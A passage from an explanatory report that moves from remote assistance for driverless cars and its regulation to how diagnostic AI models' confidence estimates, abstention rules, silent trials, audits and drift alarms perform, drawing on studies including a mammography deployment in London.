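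Zoox is a partial exception. NHTSA has exempted its vehicles from some of the usual rules, and the exemption expressly allows remote assistance, subject to training and reporting requirements. In March 2026 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was drafting a bill to set industry-wide standards for helpers' location and qualifications, for signal delay, and for what companies must report. Compulsory reporting would probably do the most good, because regulators cannot judge whether there are enough helpers without knowing how often cars need them.

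International rules do not yet cover remote help, because UN Regulation 157 is written for cars with a driver inside and the broader UN rules adopted in June 2026 are not yet in force.

California goes further than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox cites in its letter. Nuro reports that the DMV also reviews Nuro's California helpers and adds them to the company's permits. Another state law, AB 1777, covers how companies communicate with emergency services and keep their cars away from emergency scenes. After the blackout, San Francisco officials pressed Waymo to comply with these requirements.

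The DMV can also restrict where the cars drive. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. In June, the company had recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. More helpers would do little to prevent this kind of failure, because a car that does not recognise a closure may not request help.

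## When confidence estimates are wrong, and how to catch it

A diagnostic model that is confident in a wrong answer will not hand the case over to a doctor, just as a self-driving car that fails to detect a lane closure will not hand control to the driver. These mistakes often cluster in one disease, clinic or group of patients, and a good overall average can hide them.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

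Lechuga López and colleagues tested MedFuse, a model that combines intensive-care records with chest X-rays to estimate the probability of each of 25 conditions. Its average ECE was only 2.1%, and its AUC was 0.739. The researchers then let it abstain on its most uncertain predictions and recalculated the AUC on the rest. Averaged over all abstention thresholds, the AUC fell to 0.705, although results varied widely.

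| Version of the model | AUC on all cases | AUC with abstention | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
| With extra weight on rare conditions in training | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |

Part of the fall may come from the model's use of entropy to measure uncertainty. Entropy is highest at a probability of 50%, and for a rare condition nearly all the probabilities are well below that, so the patients with the most uncertain predictions are the ones with the highest predicted risk. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of a condition, and 30 of them have it. It gives 900 others a 2% chance, and 18 have it. If the model abstains on the first 100, all the remaining patients have the same score, so the AUC drops from 0.78 to 0.50.

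Deferral still helps in that example. If the model answers "no" for everyone, its error rate falls from 4.8% to 2.0% once doctors take over the 100 riskier patients. A lower AUC after abstention is therefore a warning, but a hospital also needs to count the missed diagnoses among the cases the model keeps, of which there are 18 here.

The researchers blame miscalibration in the rarer class. Calibration error averaged 49% among patients who had a condition and 9% among those who did not. Abstention also tended to work worst for the conditions with the largest error among patients who had them. But calibration error measured only on sick patients will be high for any rare condition that is hard to detect. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives everyone the average risk would be confidently wrong about every patient who has the disease. The 49% therefore reflects missed diagnoses as well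 as badly scaled probabilities.

Temperature scaling does not reorder the cases, which would explain why it made no difference when the model abstained. Giving rare conditions more weight in training helped on average, but Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains as small, uneven across conditions and rarely statistically significant. The weighting also more than doubled the average ECE. A hospital that chose the version with the lowest ECE would have picked temperature scaling and seen no improvement from abstention.

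### Confidence that depends on the answer

*Answer or Defer?* tested eight openly available models on single slices from brain scans, asking whether each slice contained a tumour or other gross abnormality. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold gave any model an error rate of 5% or less on the answers it kept, even when the researchers searched for the best threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24% of the slices, and the others could keep at most 2.5%.

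Gemma's confidence depended almost entirely on which answer it gave. It averaged 97% for "yes" answers and 91% for "no" answers, whether or not they were correct. A threshold could therefore do little more than accept the "yes" answers and defer the "no" answers. This helped somewhat among the glioma patients, where 70% of the slices were abnormal and "yes" was more often right. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, so Gemma's confidence was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

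Testing only on healthy people would have favoured the wrong models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% error limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring anything, because its answer was rarely "yes". In the glioma patients, it detected only 4% of the abnormal slices.

All eight models were poor at this task, and a specialised product that analyses the whole scan could do much better. But higher accuracy does not by itself make confidence more useful. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), an earlier audit of brain-scan models, found that the most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong. Between a third and a half of all the models' answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%.

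### Calibration on data from somewhere else

A model that is well calibrated at one hospital may not be at the next. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, blurred and otherwise distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on the original photographs, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased, while ensembles stayed better calibrated.

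Artificial distortions only roughly approximate the effect of a new scanner or a different population. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models and tested them on real shifts in the data across eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and chest X-rays from different populations. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated after the shift than models trained from scratch. Newer methods designed for such shifts were not consistently better than simple ones.

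The most effective correction for a single network was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about a tenth as many as the real images, and then fit the temperature as usual. This probably works by lowering the network's confidence on all images, which would also explain why it often worsened calibration on familiar ones. For ensembles, adding textures tended to make calibration worse, and calibrating each network normally before averaging worked better.

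Deferral can also look better than it is when new data differ from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model for images of the digestive tract on images of a different resolution. When the model kept the quarter of cases it was most certain about and deferred the rest, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Most of the improvement came from healthy cases, and specificity reached 98.5%. Sensitivity was 61%, so the model still missed about four in ten of the abnormal cases it kept.

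A shift can also change whether the model or the clinician should decide. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reports that AI was right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3% when the tests took place in the country or city where the model was developed. Elsewhere the figures were 74.1% and 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A deferral rule fitted where the model was developed would leave too many cases to the model elsewhere.

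### Google's mammography model in London

The clearest example of a shift in medical practice comes from London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the results of running Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites there between November 2023 and February 2024. The system read 9,266 exams from two screening services, but its output did not affect any woman's care.

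The researchers had set a separate operating point for each service using data from around 2016, aiming for high sensitivity at a recall rate the service could handle. After about two weeks, they found that the system would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first human reader. They chose new operating points using the exams collected so far and continued.

| | AI recall rate, service 1 | First reader, service 1 | AI recall rate, service 2 | First reader, service 2 |
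|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original operating point | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted operating point | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The model could still rank the exams. Its AUC for each breast was 0.98, the same as on the old records when the researchers counted only cancers found at screening. This can happen when most scores rise together. If the cut-off is 50 and every score rises by 10, the order of the exams stays the same, but exams that used to score between 40 and 50 now lead to a recall.

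The researchers identified several likely causes. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. The newer machines had since become more common. The human readers had also become more cautious about recalling women, which widened the gap. The mix of women had changed too, and cancer was more common in the second period.

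The correction only partly worked. The researchers wanted the system's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met that target, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points, or 53 extra flags for every 1,000 women. Rates also varied so much from week to week that the researchers had trouble telling drift from chance.

Recall rates were the only quick guide, and they don't measure how many cancers a new operating point would miss. The deployment included just 73 cancers found at screening. If the system had caught 90% of them, the margin of error on that figure would have been about 7 percentage points either way. It was also not yet known which of the other women would develop cancer before their next screen.

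People may not act on a correct warning even when the system has a good operating point. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study in which 22 readers, working in pairs, settled 8,732 cases from old records. They overruled the system's correct decisions to recall 93 women with cancer. Most of these cancers had originally been found between screens or at the next round, so they were hard to see.

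### Unequal effects on patient groups

Deferral can raise a model's average accuracy while leaving some patients worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) gives the example of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

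Suppose 100 such patients have X-rays. With no tube visible, the model reports "no effusion" with high confidence for 60 of them. It has low confidence in its answers for the other 40 and gets 30 of those right, so its accuracy in this group is 30%. If it defers those 40 cases, its accuracy on the rest falls to 0%, because all 60 answers it keeps are wrong. Deferring uncertain cases may still raise its accuracy for the much larger group of patients in whom the tube is a good clue.

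Jones and colleagues found versions of this pattern in all five of their datasets. With photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-off group fell steadily as the model abstained more. With chest X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In a language task, accuracy improved for every group, but the gap widened. When the model answered only half of the questions there, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

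Later work on chest X-rays fits this explanation. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined a model that detects a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a drain. The model was overconfident for everyone, but slightly less so for patients who already had a drain.

A single threshold can also produce different error rates in different groups. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a study by Glocker and colleagues in which each model used one threshold for all patients. On a combined measure of sensitivity and specificity for pleural effusion, the models did about 11% worse for Black patients than the average across groups. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a model for detecting airway obstruction had a sensitivity 32 percentage points lower in Asian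 patients than in White patients and a specificity 14 points higher. Obstruction was less common among the Asian patients, which may have lowered their scores.

Such gaps do not always appear. Google's system showed no consistent pattern of worse results by age, ethnicity, breast density or deprivation when tested on 115,973 older exams. But the test provided little evidence about the smallest groups, such as women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers.

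Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then helped every group, but the training data had to be labelled by group. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, also need group labels, but only during training. They train a separate model for each group, and another network uses the image to set each model's weight and determine whether to involve a clinician. They report a better balance between accuracy, fairness and workload than methods that address only fairness or only deferral.

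Calibrating separately for each group is simpler, but it requires enough patients in each one. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) shows that in conformal prediction, if a hospital has n past patients from a group and uses their highest score as the cut-off, the prediction sets will contain the truth with an average probability of n / (n + 1). With nine patients that is 90%, even if the hospital asked for 95%. It needs at least 19 patients to reach 95%, and far more for a stable result.

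### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images

Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the model is less confident in its mistakes than in most of its correct answers. If a model is 98% confident both in its correct answers and in its mistakes on an unfamiliar kind of image, any threshold that defers the mistakes also defers the correct answers. When Ovadia and colleagues gave pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods assigned the letters to a digit with high confidence.

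A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs is the usual remedy, but it can miss some of them. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods, partly on images of skin with ink marks, which the skin model had never seen in training. One common method's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a skin lesion, than for black ink, which does not.

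An engineer would expect the opposite, since black ink looks less like anything the model was trained to examine. Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to the way many detectors measure unfamiliarity. These detectors discount features that vary a lot among the training images, because a large change in such a feature is normal. Colour is one of those features, so a detector can discount the change that makes black ink unusual. The effect was larger for detectors based on a network's inner features than for those based on its confidence. Removing the most colour-sensitive features improved several of the feature-based detectors.

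Results on everyday photographs are also a poor guide for a hospital choosing a detector. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 methods on tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, and found that the best methods for everyday photographs are unlikely to be the best for medical images. These detectors also don't catch confident mistakes on ordinary medical images, such as the missed cancer in the Dutch data, so a hospital can find those mistakes only by checking some of the cases the model was sure about.

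### Silent trials and local recalibration

The London deployment was a silent trial, in which a model runs on real cases but clinicians do not see its output. *TRIAGE* recommends this design for detecting shifts and changes in calibration, because the model cannot influence the clinicians' decisions it is compared with. A silent trial also exposes practical faults, such as images that never reach the software.

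A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will behave once they see the model's answers or learn that it has deferred. Jabbour's experiment suggests that this information can change their accuracy, so a hospital still needs a supervised period of real use after the trial. Hospitals have little official guidance on designing either stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare. The paper also reports little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adjust or retire models in routine use.

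After a silent trial, a hospital that uses only a cut-off on a score can correct the model by moving the cut-off, as the London team did. If the hospital's rule depends on true probabilities, it has to refit the temperature or a similar correction on local cases with known outcomes. Neither change helps if the new machines have made the model worse at ranking cases, and the developer may then have to retrain it.

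Getting enough outcomes is difficult. The London researchers estimate that a check on sensitivity needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening for each group of women, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 exams, to keep the margin of error within 5 percentage points. At the pace of their deployment, the two services together would need two to three months to check sensitivity for all women combined, and about two years for an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of the women.

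If the model flags a fixed share of exams, for example the top 5%, the cut-off moves with the scores, so the workload stays stable when a new machine inflates every score. But the model will still flag the same share of exams if a clinic starts to see twice as many cancers.

### Why outcomes for cleared cases arrive late or never

When a model defers a case or raises an alarm, someone examines the patient, and the hospital usually finds out within weeks whether the patient is ill. A patient the model clears gets no further tests, so the hospital may not discover a mistake until the patient develops symptoms or returns for the next screen. The retrospective part of the London research therefore followed women for 39 months, slightly longer than the usual gap between screens.

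Some outcomes never reach the hospital because a woman moves away, skips her next screen or is diagnosed elsewhere. The researchers found that local databases were missing some interval cancers, so they added known cases to match each service's reported rate. They also replaced women under 67 who had no later screen with similar women who had one. This made the "healthy" label more reliable, but it may have removed women whom screening already serves badly.

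Even a late diagnosis may not show whether the mammogram was misread, because the cancer may have grown since then. Radiologists who look back at the image already know that the woman had cancer, which makes a faint shadow easier to see.

### Auditing cases the model was sure about

Sending readers a random sample of the exams the model cleared would show the hospital sooner whether the model is missing disease, and could also help readers keep their skills. The sample has to be random because checking only the least confident cases would miss the confident mistakes. Readers also shouldn't know which exams are part of the audit, since knowing that the model found nothing may make them look less carefully.

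The rule of three gives the size of sample needed. If the model misses a share p of the cases it clears, the chance of finding no miss in n cases is

(1 − p)^n.

To rule out a miss rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less. Solving for n gives approximately

n = 3 / p.

To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 cleared cases with no misses. If it finds one miss, it needs about 47,000 cases in total. An audit of 1,000 cases with no misses shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which is about a third of the cancer rate among all women screened in England.

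The two London services would take years to collect such a sample. They screened about 9,300 eligible women in roughly two months, a rate of about 55,000 a year. If a model cleared 60% of the exams and readers audited a tenth of those, they would audit about 3,300 exams a year and take nine years to reach 30,000. By then the services would probably have new machines and new software, so the early results would no longer apply. Ten such pairs of services could finish in under a year if they used the same version of the software and pooled their results.

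Human readers also miss cancers. If they find only two-thirds of the cancers in the sample, the audit needs 45,000 exams instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. A later check against cancer registries can find some of the cancers they missed.

A target of 1 in 10,000 may be too strict. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found one cancer for every 4,300 exams that the software had classed as normal. An audit of 30,000 such exams would find about seven cancers on average, so the software would almost certainly fail. A fairer target would be the rate at which two radiologists miss cancers in the same kind of exam, but measuring that also takes years of follow-up.

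### Drift alarms

Between audits, a hospital can track numbers it can measure without knowing outcomes, such as the share of exams the model flags or defers, the average score for each machine, and how often clinicians overrule the model. An alarm goes off when one of these changes more than chance would explain.

Suppose a service screens 400 women a week and the model normally flags 5% of them, or 20. The weekly number will usually vary randomly between 7 and 33. If the rate jumps to 12%, as it did in London, the model will flag about 48 women a week, and an alarm set at 34 will almost certainly go off in the first week. If the rate rises only to 6%, the same alarm will take more than half a year on average to go off. Setting the alarm lower would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

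These alarms are much worse at detecting missed cancers. About nine in 1,000 women have a cancer that screening can find. If the model suddenly began missing a quarter of those cancers, the share of exams it flagged would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from normal weekly variation. The hospital therefore needs the audit to protect patients from wrong "normal" results, even if the alarm prevents a surge in needless recalls.

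Hospitals also have reason to repeat the silent trial after planned events, such as a new X-ray machine, a software update or a change in who is eligible for screening, without waiting for an alarm to go off. In London, comparing the two machine models in the older records would have given some warning of the problem.

### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, which covers most diagnostic software. The maker has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, design it so that people can oversee and override it, and collect data on its performance throughout its life. The design must also help users stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals have to assign trained staff to oversee the system. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November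 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until 2 August 2028. The EU's existing medical device rules already require clinical evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic AI under its general rules for medical devices. Makers need its authorisation for most such software and must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, under which makers collect and act on user feedback. The agency does not always require a person to confirm results. For example, it authorised LumineticsCore for eye screening without requiring this.

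FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how a maker can get changes approved in advance, such as resetting a threshold when new machines arrive. The maker has to specify the changes and how it will test them. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers report results for different patient groups and describe how they will monitor performance after sale, but FDA guidance is not binding. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's general rules set a maximum miss rate for cases that software clears alone, or a minimum audit size.
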